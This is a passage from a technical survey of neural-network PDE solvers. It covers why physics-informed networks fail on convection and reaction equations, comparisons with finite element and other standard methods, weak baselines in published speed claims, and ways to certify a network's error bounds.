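These guarantees weaken quickly if the new inputs come from a different distribution. If the new distribution's density is at most $K$ times the old one, the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt K$, but $K$ can be enormous in many dimensions. Suppose each training input is a sum of 1,000 waves with independent, normally distributed strengths, and the standard deviation of each strength is 1 per cent smaller in the new inputs. Then $K=0.99^{-1000}\approx23{,}000$, and the bound on the error rises from 0.01 to about 1.5. If the standard deviations are 1 per cent larger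 instead, $K$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The actual error would probably change very little in either case, but proving this requires a bound on how quickly the outputs of both the true operator and the network can change as the input changes.

The average error does not bound the error on inputs that the training distribution never produces, so an operator trained only on small starting temperatures can miss a blow-up however small its average error is.

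## Why do physics-informed networks fail on equations that standard methods solve?

A PINN learns from the equation alone, so the limits on learning from solved examples do not apply to it. It can still fail on problems that other methods find easy. Consider a wave that travels around a ring of length $2\pi$ at speed $\beta$:

$$u_t+\beta u_x=0,\qquad u(x,0)=\sin x.$$

The solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. A finite-difference program can compute it with no error except rounding if each time step lasts as long as the wave takes to cross one grid cell, because each step then copies every value to the next grid point. With 1,000 grid points and $\beta=30$, reaching time 1 takes about 4.8 million copies, a fraction of a second on a laptop. The solution is smooth and computable, and small networks can approximate it well, so the impossibility theorems would not explain a PINN's failure here.

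### The experiments of 2021

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on this equation up to time 1. They also used a reaction equation, $u_t=\rho u(1-u)$, whose solution grows until it levels off at 1, and the same equation with diffusion, $u_t=\nu u_{xx}+\rho u(1-u)$. Each network had four layers of 50 $\tanh$ units. They trained the networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps, and tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2. The errors are averages over at least ten random starts.

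The PINN was accurate only for small coefficients. For the travelling wave, the relative $L^2$ error approached 100 per cent once $\beta$ exceeded 10.

They then tried two remedies with the same network. In curriculum training, the network first learns an easy equation with a small $\beta$ or $\rho$, and its weights become the starting point for a slightly harder one. In time marching, the network learns the solution on a short time interval, and its final state becomes the initial condition for the next interval. The table gives relative $L^2$ errors in per cent.

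| Equation | Plain PINN | Curriculum | Time marching, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling wave, $\beta=30$ | 90 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Travelling wave, $\beta=40$ | 96 | 5.3 | 24 |
| Reaction, $\rho=5$ | 98 | | 7.1 |
| Reaction, $\rho=10$ | 99.6 | | 7.5 |
| Reaction with diffusion, $\rho=5$, $\nu=2$ | 51 | | 1.2 |
| Reaction with diffusion, $\rho=5$, $\nu=6$ | 96 | | 1.7 |

The time-marching runs for the travelling wave used 10,000 collocation points. With the same number, the plain PINN had errors of 74 and 83 per cent. Curriculum training also reduced the error for the reaction equation, by a factor of 10 to 100 when $\rho$ was between 5 and 10. The same network could reach an error of 2 per cent at $\beta=30$, so its size did not cause the failure.

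### Flat answers that ignore the initial condition

The zero function satisfies the travelling-wave equation exactly. A network that returns zero everywhere has no residual inside the region, and its mean-square error in the initial condition is only $\tfrac12$. Before the network has learned to move the wave, training pushes it towards this answer. Take the candidate $c\sin x$, which does not move. Its loss is

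$$\tfrac12\big(\beta^2c^2+(1-c)^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $c=1/(1+\beta^2)$. For $\beta=1$ the best height is $\tfrac12$, but for $\beta=30$ it is $\tfrac1{901}$, so the wave almost disappears.

Another low-loss candidate is a wave that moves correctly but fades to nothing by time 1, $(1-t)\sin(x-\beta t)$. It meets the initial condition, and its loss is $\tfrac12$ for every $\beta$. The trained networks behaved similarly, giving reasonable answers at early times and poor ones after a certain point. Time marching raises the loss of such fading, because a wave that fades to nothing over an interval of length 0.1 has a mean-square residual of 50 on that interval.

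For the reaction equation, the networks returned values close to zero everywhere. The starting shape is a bump of height 1, and at its peak the true solution stays at 1 for all time. Suppose the candidate at the peak is a constant height $c$. With equal weights, its loss is

$$\rho^2c^2(1-c)^2+(1-c)^2.$$

For $\rho=5$ this loss is zero at $c=1$, but it also has a local minimum of about 0.96 at $c\approx0.04$, and between them it rises to 1.8. Gradient descent that starts near $c=0$ ends up at the local minimum, which exists only when $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. A real network's output can vary in time, so this calculation is a simplification, but it fits the experiments, in which errors were moderate for $\rho$ from 2 to 4 and close to 100 per cent from 5 upwards.

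Later work has reduced these errors in some cases. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) trains one network for a range of coefficients. It reduced the error from 98 to 1.7 per cent for the reaction equation with $\rho=5$, and from 57 to 9 per cent for a travelling wave with $\beta=30$ and the starting shape $1+\sin x$. A constant answer of 1 would have an error of 58 per cent on the wave problem, so the plain PINN had probably failed to capture the wave at all. Curriculum training had already reached 2 per cent on almost the same test in 2021, and the copying scheme is exact.

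### Derivatives make training badly conditioned

A standard method and a PINN can start from the same equation and face very different numerical problems. For a rod of length $\pi$ with its ends in ice, the steady temperature obeys $-u''=f$. Write the candidate as a sum of waves, $u=\sum_{n=1}^N a_n\sin nx$, and let $a_n^*$ be the true strengths. The mean-square residual is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{n=1}^N n^4\,(a_n-a_n^*)^2.$$

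An error in the tenth wave therefore adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the first. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves slowly in the shallowest one. Reducing the error in $a_1$ tenfold takes about 23,000 steps with ten waves and about 230 million with 100.

The finite element method avoids most of this. It solves a system of linear equations whose condition number grows like $N^2$, and squaring the residual would raise that to $N^4$. For the rod, elimination solves the system in one pass, however badly conditioned it is, and the only errors in this step come from rounding.

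A network's parameters are not wave strengths, so these step counts do not apply to it directly. Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that the condition number of a PINN's residual term grows like $(\beta N)^2$ for the travelling wave and $(\nu N^2)^2$ for diffusion, where $N$ is the number of grid points needed to resolve the solution. By this estimate, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 30 with $N$ fixed multiplies the condition number by 900. They stress that the estimate is rough and that conditioning is only one factor. Strong diffusion, for example, has a large condition number but quickly produces a nearly constant solution, which is easy to learn.

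In plots of the loss around trained networks, the surface was smooth for $\beta=1$ and became rugged and lopsided as $\beta$ grew. Giving the residual less weight made the surface smoother, but the error stayed high because the network no longer satisfied the equation.

The weights matter in other problems too. Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, solved $-\Delta u=1$ on a square with a slit cut into it, with $u=0$ on the edges and the slit. Training for 200,000 steps produced a usable answer with a weight of 100 on the boundary term, but not with a weight of 1 or 10,000. No general rule gives the right weight in advance.

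### Shocks and the wrong norm

The squared residual can also prefer a bad answer to a good one. The steady Burgers equation on the interval from $-1$ to 1 is

$$u\,u_x=\nu u_{xx},\qquad u(-1)=1,\quad u(1)=-1.$$

For $\nu=0.001$, the solution is $-\tanh(x/2\nu)$ up to a negligible error, and it falls from 1 to $-1$ in a thin layer around 0. The table compares two wrong candidate solutions.

| Candidate | $L^2$ error | Integral of the squared residual |
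|---|---|---|
| $-\tanh(x/4\nu)$, the same layer but twice as wide | 0.024 | 16.7 |
| $-x$, a straight line with no layer | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The straight line has 34 times the error of the almost correct layer but only a twenty-fifth of its loss. Inside the layer, $u\,u_x$ and $\nu u_{xx}$ are each of order $1/\nu$, so a slightly wrong layer width leaves a large residual there. As $\nu$ shrinks, the loss of the almost correct layer grows like $1/\nu$, while the loss of the straight line stays the same.

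Finite volume methods avoid this difficulty because they balance what flows into and out of each cell, and that balance remains well defined across a jump. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Solving Cauchy Problems with PINNs*, tested a time-dependent Burgers equation with $\nu=0.001$, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Two optimisers both produced smooth answers without the shock. Networks trained directly on values of the true solution reproduced the shock.

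The experiment does not isolate the effect of the shock, however, because its loss also lacks a boundary term. Information enters through both ends of the interval in this problem, so the loss does not fully determine the solution. Raissi and colleagues included boundary data when they trained a network on Burgers' equation with about three times the viscosity, and their network was accurate. Sharp layers are hard for PINNs, but PINNs can sometimes resolve them.

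When a solution forms a genuine kink or jump, a small residual may not even identify the right solution. Wang and colleagues give the equation $u_t+u_x^2=0$ with $u=0$ at the start. The solution that makes physical sense is zero for all time. But for every $a>0$, the function

$$u_a(x,t)=-\max\big(0,\ a^2t-a|x|\big)$$

also satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks. It describes a dent that opens from nothing at $x=0$ and keeps growing. The loss of $u_a$ is zero, and a $\tanh$ network that rounds off the kinks can make its loss as small as we like. Many conventional schemes add a little artificial diffusion, which rules out the dent.

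Jumps also limit how accurate training can make the network. A $\tanh$ unit becomes a step only as its weight goes to infinity. As the step steepens, fewer sample points lie on its slope, and points elsewhere contribute a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Training stops when the step is about as narrow as the gap between samples. With samples 0.001 apart, the networks trained on true values never got their $L^2$ error below about 0.03. Grid methods share part of this limit because they also blur a jump over about one cell.

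### A loss that many wrong functions minimise

A network can have a large error without increasing its loss if it still satisfies the equation at every collocation point. Langer proved that networks can produce such errors for any PDE and any fixed set of points. For example, the equation $u'=a$ with $u(0)=u_0$ has the unique solution $az+u_0$. If the collocation points are $0.1,0.2,\dots,1$, the loss depends only on the slope at those ten points and the value at 0. A ReLU network can follow the true solution until just past 0.1, rise to 100 above it before 0.2, and then continue with slope $a$. Its loss is zero, but it is wrong by 100 from 0.2 onwards.

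Theorem 3.5 of the paper generalises this to any finite set of collocation points and to networks of any width with ReLU units or smooth units such as $\tanh$. If the loss has a minimiser $\hat u$ among these networks, it has infinitely many. The proof constructs a network $\Phi$ that is not identically zero but whose value and relevant derivatives vanish at every collocation point. The function $\hat u+\lambda\Phi$ then has the same loss as $\hat u$ for every $\lambda$, and its distance from the true solution grows without limit as $\lambda$ grows.

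The theorem does not predict which minimiser training will find. It also applies only to networks wide enough to contain $\Phi$, and many PINNs have fewer parameters than collocation points. Users often draw new random points at every training step, so the error of any one $\Phi$ soon shows up in the loss. It is an open question whether limiting the size of the weights would restore a single minimiser.

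The square with a slit shows that the problem can arise in practice. Langer built one network to be exactly zero on the edges and the slit, and trained it on 1,501 interior collocation points. The loss fell to $6\times10^{-8}$, but the answer looked as if the slit were not there. The network apparently rose steeply beside the slit, where there were no collocation points. The run with boundary weight 100 gave a reasonable answer, although its loss was about 100 times larger.

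A variant called the finite-difference PINN replaces the exact derivatives in the loss with differences between neighbouring grid values. For $u'=a$, the loss then contains terms such as

$$\Big(\frac{u_\theta(0.2)-u_\theta(0.1)}{0.1}-a\Big)^2.$$

A ramp between 0.1 and 0.2 now changes the loss, because it changes the difference. Langer proves that if the grid equations have exactly one solution, every network with zero loss matches that solution at every grid point. On the square with the slit, this variant found the right solution.

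The finite-difference variant only partly fixes the problem. The network can still take any values between the grid points, so the loss still has infinitely many minimisers, and training is still non-convex and may stall before reaching one. Even perfect training would only match the accuracy of the finite-difference scheme, whose solution a standard solver can compute directly. On a nonlinear Schrödinger equation, the variant had an error of 6.4 per cent after 350,000 steps, compared with 3.3 per cent for an ordinary PINN after 20,000.

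### PINNs against finite elements

*Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods on six problems, using several mesh sizes and network sizes. Finite elements ran on a 12-core processor and PINNs on a graphics card, with times averaged over ten runs. The comparison counts the time to solve the equations on a given mesh for finite elements and the training time for PINNs, but not the effort of choosing learning rates and loss weights. It measures the $L^2$ error against exact solutions for Poisson's equation and against a very fine finite element solution for the other problems.

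| Problem | How many times faster finite elements were | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | 100 to 1,000 | Finite elements better overall |
| Poisson, 2D | 10 to 1,000 | Finite elements better |
| Poisson, 3D | 10 to 1,000 | PINNs equal or better in most cases |
| Allen–Cahn, 1D | 100,000 to 1 million | Similar for the larger networks |
| Schrödinger, 1D | about 100 | Finite elements better |
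| Schrödinger, 2D | 100 to 1,000 | Finite elements better, mainly in the imaginary part |

The Allen–Cahn equation describes how a mixture separates into two phases, with an interface whose thickness depends on $\varepsilon$. The PINN could not learn the initial condition until Grossmann and colleagues trained it on that condition alone for 7,000 steps and then gave the condition 1,000 times its normal weight in the loss. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, no network came close to the solution, although the finite element method worked on a fine mesh. The result surprised the researchers, because they had expected networks to do well on a solution that is nearly 0 or 1 everywhere.

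A trained PINN was often faster to evaluate at new points. For Poisson's equation in two and three dimensions, it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than interpolating the finite element solution, but this made up for the training time only if the user needed an enormous number of values. The study tested the basic PINN of 2017, not the later remedies, which lower the error but also train in stages.

### Weak baselines

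Neural operators seem to do better, since many papers report speed-ups of 100 or 1,000 times. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked those comparisons in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method for solving a fluid-related PDE. They left out PINNs because standard methods were already known to be faster. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method.

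The review judged each of the 76 papers by two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. The first rule matters because any solver gets faster on a coarser grid. If a network has an error of 1 per cent, comparing it with a solver run to 0.001 per cent mostly measures the time the solver spends on extra accuracy. The review found that 60 of the 76 papers, or 79 per cent, broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful.

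McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the neural solver in seven. The most cited of these papers, which introduced the Fourier neural operator, had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times for two-dimensional fluid flow over a solver on a 64 by 64 grid. The network was only 7 times faster than a different method that used a 7 by 7 grid with a quadratic polynomial in each cell. In another paper, the network was 24 times faster than its original baseline but 10 times slower than the new one.

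Even these comparisons are biased towards the networks, because they include only the time to solve one problem, not the computation needed to produce the solved examples and train the network. The review covers only forward problems in fluid mechanics and relies on two people's judgement of which methods are efficient, though they explain each judgement.

Published results may also be a biased sample. Of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. In a random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluids, only seven compared the network's speed with that of a standard method. McGreivy and Hakim argue that researchers tend to leave out this comparison when they expect the network to be slower.

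### When repeated queries pay for training

Repeated use is the strongest case for a neural operator. Suppose a user trains on $N$ solved examples, each of which costs $d$ to produce and $t$ to train on. A network answer costs $s$, and a standard solver of the same accuracy costs $c$. The network saves money after

$$\frac{N(d+t)}{c-s}$$

queries. If $d$ is at least as large as $c$, this number is always greater than $N$.

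Suppose 10,000 training examples take one minute each to generate, training takes another week, and the network then solves each new problem in one second. If the standard solver also takes a minute per problem, the network breaks even after about 20,000 problems. But if the standard solver can match the network's accuracy in two seconds on a coarser grid, the network saves only one second per problem and breaks even after about 1.2 million.

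In their review *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a Fourier neural operator with multigrid, an efficient standard method that works on several grids at once, on the problem of water seeping through rock. They counted the computation for data, training and queries. For errors below 1 per cent, the operator needed more than 30,000 queries to break even with multigrid. With 1,000 training examples, the break-even point rose from about 30,000 queries on a 64 by 64 grid to 900,000 on a 512 by 512 grid. The operator became slower as the grid grew. Its error depended on its training data and not on the grid, so a coarse multigrid solution could still match it. With fewer examples on the finer grid, the operator never broke even.

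They also recalculated the speedup for the main application in the original Fourier neural operator paper. The network answered each query 440 times faster than the solver, but the whole task was only about 1.5 times faster when the time for data and training was included.

A user with many queries should also consider a reduced basis method, which solves a few cases accurately and then approximates later solutions as combinations of them. It can come with proven error bounds. But in the rock problem that Huang and colleagues studied, the conductivity jumps between values at irregular boundaries, and the method would need to combine 125 to 335 solutions to match the network's error. Setting up the equations for each new rock would alone limit its speed-up to about 20 times. A neural operator therefore has an advantage on this problem if the user has enough queries.

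### High dimension and unknown coefficients

Grid methods are impractical in high dimensions, for example in pricing options on many assets, but the computation a PINN needs depends on its network and its sample points. In experiments by Grossmann and colleagues, training a PINN on Poisson's equation took no more computation in three dimensions than in two. In high dimensions, however, the fair comparison is with Monte Carlo methods, which compute the solution at one point at a time, whereas a network covers a whole region.

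PINNs are also convenient for inverse problems, where the user wants to find an unknown coefficient from measurements of the solution. Training adjusts the coefficient along with the network's weights, and the measurements add a term to the loss. Langer used the finite-difference variant to estimate the viscosity of a simulated fluid from snapshots of its velocity, including noisy ones. But McGreivy and Hakim report that PINNs do not appear to beat grid-based methods on inverse problems either. The usual alternative solves one extra PDE, called the adjoint equation, to find how the mismatch with the measurements depends on every unknown at once. Huang and colleagues consider a claim for PINNs weaker if it does not include a comparison with this method.

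### Outside the training distribution

In their March 2026 review, *Partial Differential Equations in the Age of Machine Learning*, Nooraiepour, Both and colleagues compare kinds of guarantee more than running times. The equation and the grid determine a bound on a classical method's error, while a learned solver's error depends on how closely a new input resembles the training data. They consider this difference a better basis for choosing a method than speed.

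Suppose we train a linear operator to predict the heated rod's temperature at time 0.01 from starting temperatures made of the waves $\sin x$ to $\sin 5x$. It can learn all five factors $e^{-0.01n^2}$ exactly and have no error on any input of this kind, but the data don't determine its output for $\sin 6x$. If training chooses the smallest weights that fit, that output is zero, while the true solution still has 70 per cent of its starting height. A finite-difference method handles $\sin 6x$ as well as the other waves, as long as its grid is fine enough.

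A network can have a small test error without having learned the physics. Huang and colleagues repeated a study of a network designed to learn a Green's function, which gives the temperature at one point due to a heater at another. For a rod with its ends in ice, swapping the heater and the thermometer does not change the reading, and the ends stay at the same temperature wherever the heater is. The network's test error was about $10^{-7}$, but the function it learned broke both rules. Its predictions were good for sources like those in the training set, but there was no reason to expect them to be good for others. On every non-trivial problem, Huang and colleagues also found mean-square errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than the original paper reported.

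The same review graded the claims in three influential lines of work. Claims of accuracy on inputs like the training data had good support in at least some cases, while claims about speed and generalisation had the weakest evidence. Rankings also changed with the benchmark. The Fourier neural operator beat a rival network, U-Net, on every task in one public collection but on only 20 per cent of the tasks in another.

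Long forecasts can take a network outside its training distribution even when the initial condition resembles the training data. A network that predicts one short step at a time uses each output as its next input, and these outputs gradually drift away from that data. If each step adds an error of 0.1 per cent and magnifies earlier errors by 5 per cent, the error after 100 steps is about 260 per cent. A standard solver also accumulates errors, but the user can halve the time step and see how much the answer changes.

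## Can the accuracy of a computed solution be proved?

Halving the time step shows whether a solver's answers converge, but not whether they converge to the solution of the right equation. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, made five faulty versions of a correct program that computes the electric potential around an electrode used to treat heart tissue, each with a plausible one-line bug. All five converged as the grid became finer, and one converged to an electrical impedance only 0.2 per cent from the true value.

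A posteriori verification takes a computed solution and calculates a proven bound on its error, whether the solution came from finite elements, a neural network or any other method. For a PDE, this usually requires an upper bound on the residual over the whole region, not just at sample points. It also requires a stability inequality, which guarantees that the error is at most a known constant times the residual.

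### From a small residual to a small error

Haugen and colleagues prove stability inequalities with explicit constants for the heat and wave equations. For example, the temperature $u$ in a rod of length 1 with its ends kept in ice obeys $u_t=\kappa u_{xx}$. Let $v$ be a network's output multiplied by $x(1-x)$, which makes it exactly zero at both ends. A program can compute the residual $R=v_t-\kappa v_{xx}$ because it doesn't involve the unknown solution $u$. The error $e=v-u$ is unknown, but subtracting the two equations shows that it obeys a heat equation with the residual as its source, $e_t-\kappa e_{xx}=R$.

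Multiplying this equation by $e$ and integrating along the rod gives

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2+\kappa\|e_x\|^2=\int_0^1 R\,e\,dx .$$

The right-hand side is at most $\|R\|\,\|e\|$, with $L^2$ norms along the rod. Since $e$ is zero at both ends, $\|e\|\le\|e_x\|/\pi$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\|R\|\,\|e_x\|/\pi$, which is at most $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|e_x\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2\kappa\pi^2}\|R\|^2$. The diffusion term on the left absorbs the part with $\|e_x\|^2$, and integrating over time leaves

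$$\|e(t)\|^2\le\|e(0)\|^2+\frac{1}{\kappa\pi^2}\int_0^t\|R\|^2\,ds .$$

For $\kappa=0.1$, the value used in the tests, the error at any time is at most the error in the initial condition plus 1.007 times the $L^2$ norm of $R$ over space and time.

Haugen and colleagues also bound the errors in the slope and in the rate of change. The sum of all three errors is at most

$$\Big(1+\tfrac1{\sqrt\kappa}+\sqrt\kappa\Big)\|e(0)\|+\tfrac1\pi\Big(2+\tfrac1{\sqrt\kappa}+\tfrac1\kappa\Big)\|R\| .$$

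For $\kappa=0.1$ the constants are 4.48 and 4.83. If the initial error and the residual both have norm 0.001, the sum is at most 0.0093, and the error in the temperature alone is at most 0.0020. The bound becomes looser as diffusion weakens. For $\kappa=0.001$ the constants are about 33 and 329, and the bound on the sum rises to 0.36 for the same two norms.

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, use a different inequality for equations that evolve in time. It comes from semigroup theory, which describes how the equation transforms any state as time passes. If the equation without a source multiplies the norm of a state by at most $Me^{\omega t}$ in time $t$, then

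$$\|e(t)\|\le Me^{\omega t}\|e(0)\|+\int_0^t Me^{\omega(t-s)}\|R(s)\|\,ds .$$

For the rod, $M=1$ and $\omega=-\kappa\pi^2\approx-0.99$. If the initial error is 0.001 and the residual has norm 0.001 at every moment, the bound at time 1 is 0.0010. This is half the bound from the energy estimate, because old errors decay. For a wave travelling round a ring, $M=1$ and $\omega=0$, so errors add up without decaying. Haugen and colleagues say that these semigroup bounds rely on assumptions wherever they need numerical integration, and that their own rigorous integration could replace those assumptions. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) applies error certification to Stokes flow, the slow motion of a viscous fluid.

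Some equations have a stability inequality in the maximum norm. For a steady rod of length $L$ with $-u''=a$, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, use

$$\max|v-u|\le\frac{L^2}{8}\max|R|+\delta_b,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the largest error at the ends. If the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the error lies below the parabola $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x(L-x)$, whose peak is $\varepsilon L^2/8$.

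The constant can be much larger for an equation near resonance. On a ring of length 1, solving the Helmholtz equation $-u''-k^2u=a$ multiplies a wave of frequency $2\pi$ in $a$ by $1/(4\pi^2-k^2)$. If $4\pi^2-k^2=0.01$, a residual of height 0.001 can correspond to an error of height 0.1.

### Bounding the residual everywhere

A PINN's loss samples the residual at finitely many points, but a certificate must also bound it between those points. Haugen and colleagues divide space and time into small boxes and bound the residual over each one. Suppose a one-dimensional box is 0.002 wide, the residual is 0.001 at its centre and the residual's slope there is never steeper than 1 across the box. Then the residual is at most 0.002 anywhere in the box.

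The difficult part is bounding the slopes of a network. For each box, the algorithm works through the layers in order:

1. Compute the derivatives exactly at the centre of the box.
2. Use the bound on a layer's slope and the size of the box to limit how much the input of each $\tanh$ unit can vary.
3. From that, limit how much $\tanh$ and its derivatives can vary.
4. Combine these limits by the chain rule, using the absolute values of the weights, to get limits for the next layer.

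The PDE residual contains second derivatives and the integration method needs two more, so the algorithm goes up to the fourth derivative. For a good network, $v_t$ and $\kappa v_{xx}$ may both be about 1 while their difference is 0.001, and bounding them separately would lose that cancellation. The algorithm therefore computes their difference at the centre of the box and bounds only how much it can change within the box.

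The simplest rule for integrating the squared residual treats the residual as constant in each box. A better rule also uses its slope at the centre. The gap between the proven bound and the true norm shrinks in proportion to the box width with the first rule, and to the square of the width with the second. For the initial condition of a one-dimensional heat problem, the estimated error with 500 boxes was 0.000070. The proven upper bound was 0.0031 with the constant rule and 0.000073 with the rule that uses slopes.

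Haugen and colleagues prove these bounds for exact arithmetic and do not describe any control of rounding errors. Interval arithmetic controls these errors. As *Learn and Verify* (2026) explains, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value always lies between them. The bounds can be loose because the arithmetic treats related quantities as independent. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, it puts $x(1-x)$ between 0.2 and 0.3, although the true range is 0.24 to 0.25. Dividing the inputs into smaller boxes tightens the bounds. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) combines interval arithmetic with adaptive refinement, which subdivides the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty.

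### Certified errors for heat and waves

Haugen and colleagues trained networks with an ordinary PINN loss on the unit interval, square and cube, up to time 1, with a product of sine waves as the initial shape. The networks had two to four hidden layers of 128 or 256 units. In the table, the estimated residual comes from numerical integration without an error bound, and the certified error covers the error in the solution, its slope and its rate of change.

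| Problem | Boxes in space and time | Estimated PDE residual | Proven PDE residual | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 1D | 250,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 0.0051 |
| Heat, 2D | 67.5 million | 0.00101 | 0.00102 | 0.0037 |
| Heat, 3D | 500 million, then refined | 0.00100 | 0.00190 | 0.0056 |
| Wave, 1D | 250,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
| Wave, 2D | 67.5 million | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.026 |
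| Wave, 3D | 1 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |

The initial shapes have an energy norm of about 2, so the wave errors are at most about 2 per cent. For the heat equation, a second inequality bounds the error in a stronger norm by 0.019, 0.020 and 0.035 in one, two and three dimensions. In one dimension this bounds the error at every point, because a function that is zero at both ends of the unit interval is never larger than half the $L^2$ norm of its slope. The network's temperature is therefore within 0.0095 of the true temperature at every point and time.

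The wave certificate in three dimensions does not bound the error at a point, because an error shaped like a thin spike can have a very small energy norm. A user who wants the peak pressure where a sound wave focuses would need a certificate in a stronger norm.

The computation required grows steeply with dimension, so the method suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Halving the width of the boxes in three space dimensions and time multiplies their number by 16 but reduces the excess in the proven residual only about fourfold. For the three-dimensional wave, a billion boxes still gave a proven residual 3.6 times the estimate. Random sampling avoids this growth, but it gives a probable estimate instead of a proven bound. There is probably no general shortcut to a proven bound, because integrating deep networks is provably hard under standard assumptions.

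### A test that may never stop

Given a network and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the local algorithm of Haugen and colleagues computes the certified error on coarse boxes and returns "yes" if it is below $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it halves the boxes and tries again. As the boxes shrink, the certified error approaches the bound that the stability inequality would give for the exact residuals. The algorithm stops after finitely many halvings if that bound is below $\varepsilon$ and runs for ever otherwise.

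The algorithm may therefore run for ever on a network whose true error is below $\varepsilon$. Suppose a network returns the exact temperature plus a ripple $0.001\sin(1000\pi x)$. Like the rippled candidate for the heated rod, this network has a tiny error but a huge residual, so the stability inequality guarantees only that the error is at most about 700. The user cannot tell from the failed attempts whether the network is inaccurate or the inequality is too loose.

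Lower bounds on the error can settle some of these cases. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, compute lower and upper bounds for steady and diffusive problems on complicated shapes. Their method extends the residual to a simpler region containing the shape, or restricts it to a simpler region inside the shape, so that fast solvers can be used. If the lower bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, the user knows the network is not accurate enough and can stop refining.

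The global algorithm takes a sequence of networks, such as those produced during training. It runs one step of the local algorithm on network 1, then one step each on networks 1 and 2, then on networks 1 to 3, and so on, until some network passes. Every network eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so one that never passes cannot block the rest. If the sequence contains networks that come arbitrarily close to the solution, including its second derivatives, their residuals tend to zero and the algorithm is certain to stop.

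Approximation theorems guarantee that such a sequence exists, but not that training produces one. The schedule is also impractical. If network 40 needs seven steps, it passes in round 46. By then the schedule requires 45 halvings for network 1, which in one space dimension means about $10^{27}$ times as many boxes as at the start. In practice, a user would limit the refinement of each network and give up the guarantee of stopping.

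### Certificates without a constant

Finite element methods have had a posteriori error estimators for decades. The most common ones rely on the computed solution satisfying the equation when averaged against every finite element function on the mesh, a property that a network's output generally lacks. Flux-based estimators do not need this property and apply to any approximation with the right boundary values.

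They use an identity due to Prager and Synge. For a steady rod with heat source $f$, so that $-u''=f$, take any $v$ that is zero at both ends and any flux $F$ with $-F'=f$. Then

$$\|v'-F\|^2=\|v'-u'\|^2+\|F-u'\|^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because $F-u'$ is constant and $v-u$ is zero at both ends. The error in the slope of $v$ is therefore at most $\|v'-F\|$, which a program can compute without a stability constant. Suppose $f=1$ and a solver returns $v=\tfrac18\sin\pi x$. With $F=\tfrac12-x$, the bound is 0.036, which equals the true error. With the poorer choice $F=0.4-x$, the bound is still valid but rises to 0.106.

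Dovelos requires every solver to return such a pair, a potential with the exact boundary values and a current that conserves charge exactly. If a solver returns only the potential, another program supplies the current. A small independent program then checks both conditions and computes the bound in interval arithmetic. For the electrode, this check proved that the impedance lies between 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 ohms, and it exposed all five bugs that the grid refinement had missed.

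The same checker, unchanged, tested several neural solvers. Small networks that predict the coefficients of a reduced basis gave impedance intervals at most 0.0021 per cent wide for inputs within their training range. Outside it, the intervals were 0.3 to 25 per cent wide, but they always contained the true value, so users could tell from the width that the answer was poor.

A Fourier neural operator did much worse at first. With the electrode at 1 volt, its median error at the grid points was 0.36 millivolts in one test, yet its certified intervals were over a thousand times wider than the impedance. Some grid cells near the electrode were only one nanometre thick, and an error of 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. The intervals are calculated from energy, which depends on the field, so these errors made them wider. Dovelos then moved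 the output to a better-shaped mesh, trained the network in the energy norm and doubled the number of Fourier modes in each direction. These changes narrowed the intervals to between 0.57 and 0.84 per cent in all 12 tests inside the training range.

Even so, the network saved little time. Predicting and checking one answer took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for solving the problem with FEniCSx, a standard finite element package, and checking that answer. The finite element interval was also at least 200,000 times narrower. Certified networks could save more time on larger problems, where solving takes far longer than checking.

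### Certifying a neural operator between grid points

Hsiang and colleagues' method uses stability inequalities for neural operators and covers the whole domain instead of one grid. In their example, a Fourier neural operator reads its input at 8 equally spaced points on a ring of length 1. Adding $0.1(1-\cos16\pi x)$ to the input changes none of the readings, so a check at the grid points finds no effect. But when the operator is treated as a map between functions, this addition raises its output by 0.1 everywhere.

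Their method passes upper and lower bound functions through the network layer by layer and bounds the error of every integral on the way. It also bounds derivatives up to fourth order, so for a given input it can bound the PDE residual and then the error in the solution.

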